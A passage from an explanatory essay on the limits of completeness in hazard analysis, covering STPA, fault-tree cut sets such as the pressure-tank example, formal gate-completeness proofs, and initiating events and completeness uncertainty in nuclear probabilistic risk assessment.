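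But the team also needs to know why the command was lost, and the lists of possible causes are open-ended. In one scenario, Autobrake does not brake after landing because it has not received the touchdown signal and treats the aircraft as still in the air. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, that the electronics may delay the speed signal, that a crosswind may produce conflicting signals, or that a sensor or switch may have failed. The list ends with "Etc.", and many of their other lists of causes end with "other problems".

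They know from real accidents that a crosswind can do this. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed gently in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by redirecting engine power, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and increased engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment. The method requires analysts to ask why the touchdown signal could be missing. Those who know of this accident will think of crosswinds, but others have to get that answer from another source.

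Some of the handbook's claims are stronger than this allows. The introduction says that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses". It also says that STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, omits no causes. STAMP treats accidents as failures to control a system, whereas older theories treat them as chains of component failures. The claims are plausible if they mean that STAMP excludes no kind of cause in advance, but false if they mean that a team using STPA will find every cause, because nothing prevents an analyst from stopping before filling in the "Etc." *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper that recommends Leveson's design methods, is more cautious. It says that predicting every accident scenario in a complex system is usually impossible, but that a thorough hazard analysis can help prevent whole classes of accident.

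### The 2010 dispute over an interlock

In 2016, Ladkin recalled a dispute over an incomplete example in Leveson's book. The dispute began on the University of York's mailing list for safety-critical systems, and Ladkin traces it to a message that Daniel Jackson posted on 10 October 2010 with the subject line "software hazard analysis not useful?". By Ladkin's account, Jackson found the gap through formal analysis, and Jan Sanders then found features that Jackson had missed.

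Ladkin also points to *how to prevent disasters* (2010), a talk that Jackson gave in the Netherlands three weeks later. Jackson analysed an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a door, so that nobody can touch a live power source. He called it a textbook problem and referred his audience to Leveson's forthcoming *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

Jackson writes down the requirement R, the assumptions A about the surroundings, and the specification S of the controller, then checks whether A and S together imply R. Here, R is that nobody touches the power source while it is live. Under S, the controller sends an "off" command whenever the door sensor changes from closed to open, and sends "on" only while the sensor reports a closed door. A program called Alloy searches all cases up to a certain size for a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that satisfies A and S but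 violates R.

Alloy found two counterexamples in Jackson's first draft. In the first, he had forgotten to describe the starting conditions, so the source could be live and exposed from the beginning. In the second, the controller cut the power only after someone had opened the door and touched the source. Jackson added assumptions to exclude both, and Alloy then covered a space of 2³⁶⁶ cases without finding another counterexample.

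Both counterexamples fit STPA's four types of unsafe control action. In the first, the controller does not give the "off" command, because it reacts only when the door changes from closed to open, and this door is open from the start. In the second, the controller gives the command too late. An analyst using the four types would have found the first danger only by thinking of the context "door already open at the start". Alloy found it without anyone thinking of that context, because the draft did not rule it out.

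Jackson's result is also limited, because he dealt with the late command by assuming that nobody touches the source in the step right after opening the door. This assumption reduced the histories the model allowed without changing the design. If a real operator can reach the source before the switch cuts the power, the operator can still be killed even though the proof is valid. But Jackson wrote the assumption down, so an engineer could check it against the size of the cabinet and the speed of the switch.

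Jackson also quoted a man whose family had tested an early commercial microwave oven. The man and his brother used to defeat its door interlock to make eggs explode on the kitchen counter. Jackson's model excludes this case because it assumes that opening the door always changes the sensor's reading. In a backup slide, he listed reasons why an analysis might find no flaws in an unsafe system, including a wrong assumption, a missing interaction, a badly expressed requirement and a search that was too small.

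The charge against Leveson rests mainly on Ladkin, who promotes a competing method and was writing more than five years after the event. Jackson does not say on his slides that Leveson's analysis was incomplete. Leveson could reply with a point from her 2018 handbook with Thomas, that a control structure is not an executable model but analysts can use the precise requirements from STPA to build one. On this view, a check like Jackson's is a later stage of the same work. A textbook example is also meant to teach a procedure and need not list everything.

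This is a fair defence of STPA's usefulness, but it does not settle whether the analysis is complete. If an experienced author can finish the procedure on a system as small as an interlock and still leave something out, finishing it is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The same applies to Jackson's draft, and to his revised model if Sanders did find further features.

### Leveson's comparative claims

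Leveson has generally argued that STPA finds more than older methods, not that it finds everything. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), she objected that traditional methods concentrate on failure events, which limits their ability to include software errors, complex human decisions and organisational problems. Her 2026 paper makes a similar comparison with HAZOP and does not claim that STPA is complete.

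The main evidence in that paper comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system went into operation, a qualified HAZOP team analysed it and recommended 436 actions, but did not identify the need to close a seal gas valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team later applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before startup and without knowing about the fire. Leveson reports that this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and anticipated both the causes and the necessary corrections.

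This is better evidence than a demonstration in which the analysts already know the answer. In the 2016 discussion, Rae complained to Ladkin about advocates who choose both the problem and the people who apply the technique to it. The fertiliser study partly avoids this problem, since both teams were experienced and neither knew about the flaw. However, HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team began. The case could therefore show that STPA catches something HAZOP misses, but it was poorly suited to showing how often HAZOP catches something STPA misses. It also provides little evidence about dangers that both teams missed and that have not yet caused an incident.

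Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of the published ones involve inexperienced STPA teams, very simple systems or other weaknesses in method. She calls for more comparisons, including tests of how trained analysts perform with STPA and what it costs. She argues that the process industries need better tools, "even if the answer is not STAMP and its tools".

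## Top events and minimal cut sets in fault-tree analysis

The top event of a fault tree is the undesired event from which the analyst works backwards. Leveson lists fault-tree analysis among the tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. Its advantage for assessing completeness is that an analyst can calculate every combination of entries that would produce the top event, because logic connects each entry to that event. However, the calculation cannot show whether an entry is missing.

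### How analysts build a fault tree

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the standard account of fault-tree analysis. The NRC published it after Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the agency use fault trees more widely. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on how to perform the analysis.

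Analysts begin by setting two boundaries. The external boundary separates the system from its surroundings and determines how much the analysis covers. The limit of resolution is the level of detail at which they stop. If a telephone's bell is too quiet, the external boundary can stay close to the telephone, but if there is static on the line, it has to include equipment outside the house.

The analysts then choose the top event, such as "automobile does not start when ignition key is turned". Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew only three trees, all for kinds of unwanted launch or ignition, so none would include a failure to launch after a valid order. Fault-tree analysis does not supply the top event, and nuclear analysts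 use a separate diagram, the master logic diagram, to look for disturbances that can start an accident.

Starting with the top event, analysts identify the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event in the tree. Suppose device A sends a signal to B and C, either of which can pass it to D, and D passes it to E. The top event is that no signal reaches E. Its immediate cause is that D sends nothing, either because D receives a signal and fails to pass it on or because D receives no signal. An analyst who went straight from "no signal to E" to "no input to D" would miss the failure of D itself.

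Gates join causes to their effect. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the gate's inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. Here, an OR gate joins the two ways D can send nothing. D receives no signal only if B and C both send nothing, so those two events go under an AND gate.

Vesely and colleagues look for three kinds of fault when a component is in the wrong state. In a primary fault, the component fails in conditions it was designed to withstand. In a secondary fault, it fails in conditions beyond its design. In a command fault, it works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because something else sent it a wrong signal. These categories are exhaustive in the same way as STPA's types of unsafe control action, because they come from two yes-or-no questions: whether the component itself failed and, if so, whether the conditions were within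 its design.

Command faults allow a fault tree to include accidents in which nothing breaks. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that opens properly, but at the wrong moment, because its attendant mistimes the command. This partly answers Leveson's objection, although the analyst still has to think to include the attendant in the tree.

### The pressure tank

In the handbook's best-known example, a pump fills a tank to its intended pressure in about 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a button, and a relay, K1, then keeps the control circuit live. At the intended pressure, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to the coil of a second relay, K2, whose contacts open and stop the pump. If the pressure switch sticks closed, a timer releases K1 after 60 seconds of continuous current, and K1 cuts off the control circuit.

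The top event is a rupture of the tank after pumping starts. Vesely and colleagues neglect faults in the plumbing and wiring. They also assume that the tank always ruptures if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds, because their rules forbid an analyst from relying on an unlikely event to prevent the rupture.

The tank can rupture because it fails within its design conditions or because the pump runs too long. The pump runs too long only if K2's contacts stay closed, either because they stick or because the coil still has current. The coil keeps its current only if the pressure switch stays closed and the circuit stays live. The circuit stays live if the button sticks, if K1's contacts stick or if the timer fails to release K1.

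| Basic event | Symbol | Probability in the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Tank fails within its design conditions | T | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Contacts of relay K2 stick closed | K2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pressure switch sticks closed | P | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Start button sticks closed | B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Contacts of relay K1 stick closed | K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Timer fails to open | R | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

In Boolean algebra, a plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and". Working down the tree gives:

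> Rupture = T + (pump runs too long)
>
> = T + K2 + (coil keeps its current)
>
> = T + K2 + P · (circuit stays live)
>
> = T + K2 + P · (B + K1 + R)
>
> = T + K2 + P·B + P·K1 + P·R

The last line lists the five minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to produce the top event. {T} and {K2} contain one event each, while {P, B}, {P, K1} and {P, R} contain two. The tank also ruptures if K2 and P both occur, but {K2, P} is not minimal because K2 alone is enough.

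The same formula shows how to prevent the top event. If T, K2 and P never occur, none of the five combinations can occur. An engineer who cannot make the pressure switch reliable could instead prevent T, K2, B, K1 and R.

Vesely and colleagues often set this example as an exercise. The students' most frequent mistake was to jump from the rupture directly to the pressure switch. By skipping a step, they missed relay K2, the most probable cause in the tree, even though it was in their diagram.

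The cut sets also cover only failures within the existing design. Vesely and colleagues think the system has a serious design error, because it monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would remove the timer and fit a pressure relief valve. This error does not appear in any of the five cut sets, although examining them led Vesely and colleagues to discuss it.

### The probability of a rupture

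If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. This gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ for {P, B}, the same for {P, K1}, and 1 × 10⁻⁸ for {P, R}. Adding all five cut sets gives:

> 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁵ + 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 1 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 1 in 29,000. The handbook prints 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, but its figures add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Simple addition slightly overstates the probability because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. For events this rare, the difference is negligible.

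Suppose that a short circuit can feed current to the pump motor without passing through K2. The tank would then rupture even if every relay, switch and timer worked. The tree omits this event because Vesely and colleagues chose to neglect wiring. If its probability is 1 × 10⁻⁵, including it raises the total to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 29%.

The five cut sets are correctly derived and still complete relative to the original tree, but the short circuit is 625 times as likely as the three two-event cut sets combined. Refining the figures for those three sets would improve the estimate far less than noticing the wire. Algebra alone cannot identify the wire because it uses only events already in the tree.

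The total can also be badly wrong when no event is missing. If a power surge always disabled the pressure switch and the timer together, {P, R} would have a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁸. The total would almost quadruple, but the list of cut sets would not change. In *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, a chapter on his own method, Ladkin calls numerical fault trees controversial because they depend on assumptions of independence that often do not hold.

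### Undeveloped events

Vesely and colleagues define fault-tree analysis as a search for "all credible ways" in which the top event can occur, but they caution that a fault tree "is not a model of all possible system failures". It includes only faults that contribute to its top event, and of those, only the ones the analyst judges most credible.

Analysts use a diamond in the tree to mark an undeveloped event, whose causes they have not pursued. Vesely and colleagues allow this when the event matters too little or when the analysts lack the information to go further. The diamond doesn't show which reason applies, although the difference is important for completeness. An analyst who has shown that an event hardly matters can leave it undeveloped, but one who knows nothing about its causes may have left out the most likely one.

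The full pressure-tank tree has several diamonds. One covers tank failure caused by conditions outside the tank's design, such as extreme temperature, but excludes overpressure from the pump. Others cover secondary failures of the relays and switches. For example, K2's contacts could weld shut in heat that the relay's makers never expected.

Vesely and colleagues then remark that this tree could be considered "too complete" and remove the diamonds to simplify it before deriving the five minimal cut sets. If they had kept the diamond for K2, the algebra would have produced another single-event cut set, "K2 fails outside its design conditions", with no probability attached. The reduced tree is easier to calculate with, but its readers can no longer see where the analysts stopped tracing causes. Psychologists have used pruned fault trees to test how well people notice such gaps.

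### Proving that a gate is complete

Boolean algebra takes each gate as given, so it cannot detect a missing input. Schellhorn, Thums and Reif (2002), in *Formal fault tree semantics*, made this question precise enough for proof. The analyst builds a formal model of the system, which determines the histories that are possible, and gives each gate a condition in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. In essence, the condition is:

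A gate is complete if, in every history the model allows, the effect occurs only if the listed causes have occurred by then.

An OR gate requires at least one of its listed causes to have occurred, and one kind of AND gate requires all of its listed causes to have occurred at the same moment. If every gate in the tree is complete, preventing one event from each minimal cut set prevents the top event. This theorem justifies the handbook's reasoning about prevention, but only for the modelled system.

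Whether the gate below "pump runs too long" passes depends on the model. Its inputs are K2 sticking and the coil keeping its current. The gate passes if the model has no wiring faults, because the pump then cannot run on without one of these inputs. It fails if the model allows a short circuit around K2, which can keep the pump running without either. An engineer who overlooked the short circuit when drawing the tree could easily overlook it again when building the model.

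A complete gate can also include too many causes. As in the earlier example of two redundant units, an OR gate can pass the test where only an AND gate is correct. If an analyst made this mistake at the gate that joins the pressure switch to the live circuit, each of the six basic events would count as sufficient alone, and the calculated probability would rise to 2.95 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times the original. Every gate would still be complete, but the owners might spend money on a danger that the backup already controls.

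Deductive cause-consequence analysis (DCCA), which Ortmeier and colleagues applied to the railway crossing, catches this mistake by testing whether the listed failures are enough to allow the hazard. They developed it partly so that analysts would not have to formalise the events in the middle of the tree. These are often hard to express because a phrase such as "timer is started too early" refers to the past.

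### The Elbe tunnel

*Safety Analysis of a Radio-Based Crossing Control System Using Formal Methods* (Reif, Schellhorn and Thums, 2000) had already analysed the crossing by combining fault trees with formal specifications. *Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA)*, by Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn (2005), examined the height control at a road tunnel under the Elbe in Hamburg. Only the tunnel's new fourth tube was large enough for overhigh lorries, so the control system had to detect any such lorry heading for another tube and stop the traffic.

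The system combines light barriers across the road, which detect overhigh vehicles but not their lane, with overhead detectors, which identify the lane but cannot distinguish an overhigh lorry from an ordinary high one. The first light barrier switches on the next stage of detection, and a timer switches that stage off after 30 minutes to reduce false alarms.

Ortmeier and colleagues considered two hazards, a lorry hitting the tunnel entrance and a false alarm. They listed 12 failures, broadly defined, including a traffic jam that keeps a lorry on the approach for longer than the timer allows. They first found that a flaw in the design could allow a collision even if none of these failures occurred. If two overhigh lorries pass the first barrier side by side and then travel at very different speeds, the system can miss one of them.

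To continue the analysis, they added the side-by-side passage to the list as a thirteenth failure, reasoning that traffic rules require overhigh vehicles to keep right. They kept the event in the model as something that could happen, unlike Jackson, who excluded an awkward history by assumption, although the change may look like redefining a design flaw to save the proof. The event therefore appears in the results as one of five failures that can each lead to a collision on its own. The other four are two traffic delays in different zones and two detector errors.

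Thirteen failures have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations. Ortmeier and colleagues avoided checking most of them by testing the eight remaining failures together. No collision was possible even if all eight could occur, so no smaller combination of them could cause one. They needed only 18 proofs, which a program completed in a few minutes.

They found six failures that could each cause a false alarm on its own. Each stage has to activate the next, but an overhigh lorry driving correctly activates the early stages itself, after which one error can trigger the alarm. An analyst who only counted the stages in the design would have wrongly concluded that a false alarm needs at least two false detections.

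These results are exhaustive for the 13 failures in the model. Those failures include missed detections by the overhead detectors but not by the light barriers. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where a light barrier misses an overhigh lorry, which might prevent the later stages from ever switching on.

### Ladkin's causal diagram of a pressure tank

In his chapter, Ladkin derives the causes of a tank rupture from an explicit causal diagram instead of drawing a fault tree directly. His tank differs from the handbook's in that steam, a hydrocarbon and a catalyst enter it and react, and it has two vents. He begins with a vocabulary of 18 objects, such as pipes, valves and the substances inside, and their properties, such as "open", "ruptured" and "temperature". The hazard is pressure above a certain limit, which causes a rupture if it lasts long enough.

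An arrow in the diagram means that one thing is a necessary causal factor of another. Many of the arrows come from physics. The pressure depends on the quantity and temperature of the product and on the volume available to it, and these depend in turn on what enters the tank. At first, Ladkin treated the volume as fixed and did not analyse it further. When he compared the diagram with his list of objects, he noticed that the diagram omitted the valves on the two vents. Opening a vent increases the available volume and lowers the pressure, so noticing the omission led him to a safeguard. In the revised design, a computer opens one vent when a sensor detects high pressure, and a warning light prompts an operator to open the other.

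A program can convert such a diagram into a fault tree. In another book, Ladkin compared a tree generated from the revised design with trees that other texts had proposed for the pressure vessel. He reports that the generated tree was more accurate and therefore more helpful, and says that analysts are likely to do worse if they draw a tree from intuition. He says the published trees had no prior causal analysis that could be used to derive and check their entries. The chapter does not name specific causes that those trees missed, and Ladkin was judging his own method, so the comparison only modestly supports his claim.

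The chapter also shows how someone can overlook a cause even when a diagram permits an exhaustive check. Ladkin proposes to break each arrow in turn and see whether either vent still opens. He concludes that no single failure defeats both vents, a result he calls "easy to see". But in his own description, the same sensor triggers the computer and the warning light. If that sensor fails to respond to high pressure, neither vent opens. In fault-tree terms, this one failure disables the whole safeguard, much as the students' missing relay could defeat the handbook's controls. Checking every arrow would have exposed the problem.

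His vocabulary also limits the causes he can include. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions*, an accompanying chapter, points out that a weak riveted joint could give way at a pressure that a sound tank would withstand. Joints and rivets are not in the initial vocabulary, so this cause cannot appear in the first diagram, although a later, more detailed description could add it. The handbook's tree doesn't mention rivets either, but it covers a weak joint under T, because Vesely and colleagues count a rupture below the design pressure caused by a defective weld as a primary failure of the tank.

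## Initiating events and completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have done more than most to justify their choice of top event. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), estimates how often a plant could have a serious accident and how much harm would follow. It relies on fault trees but begins with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that can start an accident. Engineers have searched for these events in several ways since the 1970s, and regulators have set out what analysts may leave off the list and why.

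### From initiating event to release

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993) defines an initiating event as an incident that requires automatic or human action to bring the plant to a safe and steady state. Without that action, the incident can lead to severe core damage. Examples include a burst cooling pipe and the loss of electricity from the grid.

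For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safeguard in turn works or fails. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and that its emergency generators then fail one time in 100. When they fail, the grid comes back too late one time in 10. The tree for this invented example has three sequences.

| Do the generators work? | Does the grid return in time? | Result | Frequency per year |
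|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | Core stays cool | 0.0495 |
| No | Yes | Core stays cool | 0.00045 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.00005 |

The rows cover every case because each question has only two answers, and the frequencies add up to 0.05, or once in 20 years. But they cover only accidents that begin with a loss of grid power. To get the total for the plant, analysts add up the results for all the initiating events on the list:

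> Core damage frequency = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

The IAEA points out that leaving out an initiating event lowers the estimate by f × p, where f is the event's frequency and p is the probability that the safeguards fail once it has happened.

A rare event can therefore matter more than a common one. Suppose that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables the generators, and that in half of these floods grid power returns too late to prevent core damage. Such floods add 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 a year to the core damage frequency. This triples it, even though the floods are 250 times rarer than an ordinary loss of grid power.

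A PRA can stop at core damage or go further. According to NRC and EPRI's *PRA Fundamentals and Overview* (2011), a Level 1 assessment ends with the frequency of core damage. Level 2 follows the accident through the reactor and its containment building to a release of radioactive material, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and property outside the plant.

### Core damage as a hazard

Water normally covers the core of most power reactors. American regulatory guidance defines core damage as the core becoming uncovered and heating up until engineers expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage. The damage must also affect enough of the core to harm public health if the material escaped.

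This definition connects a physical state to a loss. Analysts can decide whether a sequence ends in core damage by calculating water levels and temperatures, without working out whether anyone would be hurt. In hazard analysis terms, core damage is a hazard, because it harms the public only if the material also gets out of the containment and reaches people. (Nuclear engineers often use "hazard" for fires, floods and earthquakes.) Initiating events are among the causes of core damage, so listing all of them is harder than listing all the hazards.

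A nuclear plant can hurt people without core damage. Used fuel in a storage pool is no longer part of the core, so an analyst who looked only for routes to core damage would miss an accident in the pool. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) said that a plant's owner should also want to know about health effects and contaminated land outside the plant, which he called "the real risks to the public and the environment".

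### How analysts find initiating events

A master logic diagram resembles a fault tree for the whole plant. Its top event is typically a significant release of radioactive material, and its lowest entries are the initiating events. One branch for a water-cooled reactor might run as follows:

1. Radioactive material escapes from the plant.
2. It leaves the fuel and gets past the cooling system's walls and the containment.
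3. It leaves the fuel because the fuel has overheated.
4. The fuel has overheated because it produced more heat than the coolant removed.
5. The coolant removed too little heat because it leaked out, stopped flowing or could not pass its own heat on.
6. It leaked out because a pipe broke, a valve stuck open or a tube in a steam generator burst.

A related method uses a fault tree of the plant's energy balance. Heat passes from the core to the reactor coolant, then to a secondary coolant, and then out of the plant. At each stage, analysts ask what could make the heat arriving differ from the heat leaving. The IAEA also describes methods that start from the equipment or from past events.

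| Method | What the analysts do | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering evaluation | Review each system and major component for failures, partial failures and unwanted operation | Combinations that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Operating experience | Search the records of the plant and of similar plants | Events too rare to have happened yet |
| Earlier lists | Start from the initiating events in other risk assessments | Events peculiar to this plant |
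| Failure modes and effects analysis | Trace the effects of each component failure | Accidents in which no component fails |

The IAEA notes that failure modes and effects analysis is too laborious for most nuclear assessments, although some teams have used it on control systems.

The team that assessed the Oconee plant in South Carolina combined several of these methods. It proposed candidate events, evaluated each one, and compared the results with earlier lists, including one from a previous study of Oconee. It then reviewed the plant's systems for initiating events that would also disable safeguards. One was the loss of the compressed air that operates instruments and equipment, which could shut down the reactor and also disable some of what the operators need to respond.

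Analysts then group the initiating events, because a separate event tree for each would take too long. Events belong in the same group if they make the same demands on the safeguards, even if their causes differ. At Oconee, analysts grouped a control rod dropping into the core with an ordinary reactor shutdown, since the plant is in the same condition afterwards.

Grouping initiating events by apparent similarity can hide a hazard. A burst steam generator tube loses so little coolant that it would count as a very small leak by size alone. But the coolant enters the secondary system, which opens a path around the containment, so the IAEA treats this event separately. If a team grouped it with the other small leaks, it would still be on the list, but the event tree would omit the path around the containment.

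### The physical argument and its limits

The upper part of a master logic diagram rests on physics. Let E be the heat stored in a piece of fuel, P the rate at which the fuel produces heat and R the rate at which the coolant removes it. Then:

> dE/dt = P − R

The stored heat increases only while P is greater than R. If the two start out equal, P must rise or R must fall before the fuel can begin to overheat. This follows from conservation of energy and holds whatever the cause. The argument resembles the one about minimum separation between aircraft.

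The argument has to apply to each part of the fuel, because a blocked channel can overheat one bundle while the whole core is in balance. It also has to cover the time after shutdown, when radioactive decay still produces heat.

A similar argument applies to the barriers. Engineers know where the radioactive material is and what surrounds it. Material in the core has to get through or around the fuel's metal cladding, the walls of the cooling system and the containment before it can reach the public. The analyst also needs to list the barriers for every other store of radioactive material at the plant, including the spent fuel pool.

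At the lower levels of a master logic diagram, the divisions depend more on engineering knowledge. "The coolant leaked out, stopped flowing or could not pass its heat on" is close to exhaustive for a particular cooling system, while "a pipe broke, a valve stuck open or a tube burst" lists causes that engineers have seen or imagined. The IAEA says the diagram makes completeness easier to examine than other methods do, but accepts that analysts can still miss specific causes.

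Corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio illustrates the difference. NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) describes how prolonged exposure to concentrated boric acid severely damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. Engineers at some plants had greatly underestimated this kind of corrosion because they made wrong assumptions about the leaks and the conditions around them. A hole in the lid would have let coolant escape, so any diagram with a heading for lost coolant already included the resulting accident, even though engineers had not properly understood how the hole could form.

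A general heading such as "coolant escapes" would be enough for a list of hazards, but a risk estimate also needs each event's frequency, f, and the probability that it leads to core damage, p. If analysts don't know about a corrosion process, their estimate of f can be too low. A cause that drains the coolant and also disables the emergency pumps can make p close to 1, even if p is tiny for other leaks of the same size. A diagram can therefore be complete at the level of "coolant escapes" and still give a badly wrong core damage frequency.

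### Fifty years of lists

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) introduced initiating events together with event trees. For pressurised water reactors, the most common type, it used 23 categories of general disturbance and six of coolant loss. The study changed engineers' view of which accidents mattered most by showing that small leaks and general disturbances contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, on which designers had concentrated.

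In 1978, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, examined 1,000 disturbances at 30 pressurised water reactors and expanded the 23 categories to 41. The data covered 131 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year). A later study covered 423 plant-years and 3,574 disturbances but kept the same categories.

The absence of new categories after more than three times as much experience does not establish that the list was nearly complete. Analysts could have recorded new kinds of events under EPRI's catch-all categories, such as "miscellaneous leakage in secondary system" and "spurious trips-cause unknown", without changing the list. The IAEA reports that many later assessments began with EPRI's list, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of completeness than agreement between teams that had searched separately.

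Operating experience provides little information about rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 plant-years on average, the chance of not seeing it in 423 plant-years is e⁻⁰·⁴²³, or about 66%. For an event that happens once in 10,000 plant-years, the chance is about 96%. In 1984, NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* put the usual estimate for a severe core-damage accident at about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and acknowledged that there was too little data to check this directly.

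In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had set the goal of reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and the 1984 document was fairly optimistic about meeting it. It did not treat incompleteness as the main limitation in identifying the most important accident sequences, because enough data existed that one unusual failure would probably not change the ranking. But it added that neglected issues would occasionally come up, and gave the example of pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water rapidly chills a reactor vessel that is still under pressure and may crack its wall.

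Garrick took a harsher view in 2018, saying that incompleteness would be his main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The two views are compatible because the 1984 contributors were discussing which known sequences matter most, while Garrick was discussing everything an assessment ought to include. He also thought that much of this incompleteness was a choice. Analysts knew how to include accidents that spread between reactors, damaged roads and communications, sabotage, and the long recovery process, but often left them out because regulators did not require them.

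### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC's guidance on what to do about such gaps appears in a document with the number NUREG-1855. Its current version is by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. They divide the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into three kinds:

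- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails.
- Model uncertainty arises when experts have several ways to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling, and do not agree on which is best.
- Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, trace this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

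Drouin and colleagues also distinguish omissions that analysts know about from those they do not. Known omissions may arise because a plant has no earthquake model, or because its analysts judged a failure too unlikely to include. Other contributors, such as the effects of ageing or poor organisation, may be left out because no accepted method exists for assessing them. Unrecognised omissions are events or physical processes that nobody has thought of.

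It is debatable whether completeness uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty, and Drouin and colleagues are not entirely consistent about it. They give it its own category, but elsewhere they describe the exclusion of initiating events or components as model uncertainty. They also remark that a lack of completeness is a limit on the model's scope rather than an uncertainty, and that this limit can make people uncertain about the full risk.

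There is a good case for merging the categories, because an assessment that omits the flood gives the same result as one that includes it with a frequency of zero. The omission is then an ordinary mistake in the model, or even in one of its numbers.

Analysts who are unsure which model is right can run the assessment with each candidate and compare the results. Once somebody has mentioned an omitted event, such as a flood, they can also run the assessment with and without it. They cannot do this for an event that nobody has imagined. This is a reason to separate completeness uncertainty from model uncertainty, but only for unrecognised omissions, which need different treatment. A recognised omission can reasonably count as model uncertainty.

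### Recognised omissions

The guidance from Drouin and colleagues begins with the decision the PRA has to support. If a plant's owner wants to change how it tests a pump, for example, the analysts work out which accidents the change could affect and whether the PRA covers them. If it leaves any out, the owner can extend the PRA, narrow the proposed change or show that the missing accidents hardly matter to the decision.

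Narrowing a change to the plant can be a sound way to deal with a gap in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). If the PRA does not cover accidents during shutdown, the owner can leave unchanged all the equipment that would protect the plant in such an accident. The change then cannot affect the missing part of the risk, so the PRA is complete enough to assess the narrower change, even though it still does not cover shutdown accidents.

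To show that a missing part hardly matters, analysts use screening. Sometimes a qualitative argument is enough, since an avalanche cannot hit a plant in the middle of a desert. In other cases, they compare a frequency with a threshold. Drouin and colleagues give these examples for initiating events:

| Mean frequency below | Other conditions for leaving the event out |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per year | It is below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would require at least two sets of safety equipment to fail independently of the event |
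| 10⁻⁷ per year | It is below 1% of that core damage frequency, and the event does not directly damage the core or open a way through or around the containment |
| 10⁻⁸ per year | None |

The conditions follow from the formula f × p. An event with a frequency below 10⁻⁸ cannot add more than 10⁻⁸ to the core damage frequency, even if every safeguard fails. A more frequent event can be negligible only if the safeguards are likely to work, so the analyst has to check that the event itself does not disable them.

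Analysts could abuse a screening threshold by splitting one accident sequence into many small ones. Suppose a single sequence accounts for 10% of the core damage frequency from fires. If an analyst split it into 20 equal versions, each would account for 0.5% and could be screened out under a 1% threshold. Drouin and colleagues therefore also require everything the analyst screens out to stay below 5% in total, a limit the 20 versions would exceed because together they still account for 10%.

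They also warn against dismissing a hazard after checking only its most extreme event. An analyst might show that the greatest flood considered possible at a site is too rare to matter, but a smaller flood that comes every 100 years could still damage the core often enough to count.

Analysts who do not know the risk of a missing item may still be able to put an upper limit on it. In a bounding analysis of fires, for example, they could assume that any fire in a room destroys everything inside and that nobody puts it out. If the resulting risk is still negligible, they do not need a detailed fire model. Such a result can provide the assurance that Lewis and colleagues wanted by showing that a known omission adds little risk.

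A bounding analysis covers only the worst "credible" outcome, which Drouin and colleagues define as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. If the experts share a false belief, the bound can be too low. Engineers at Moerdijk believed ethylbenzene could not react with their catalyst, so they might have bounded the effects of heating the reactor without considering an explosion.

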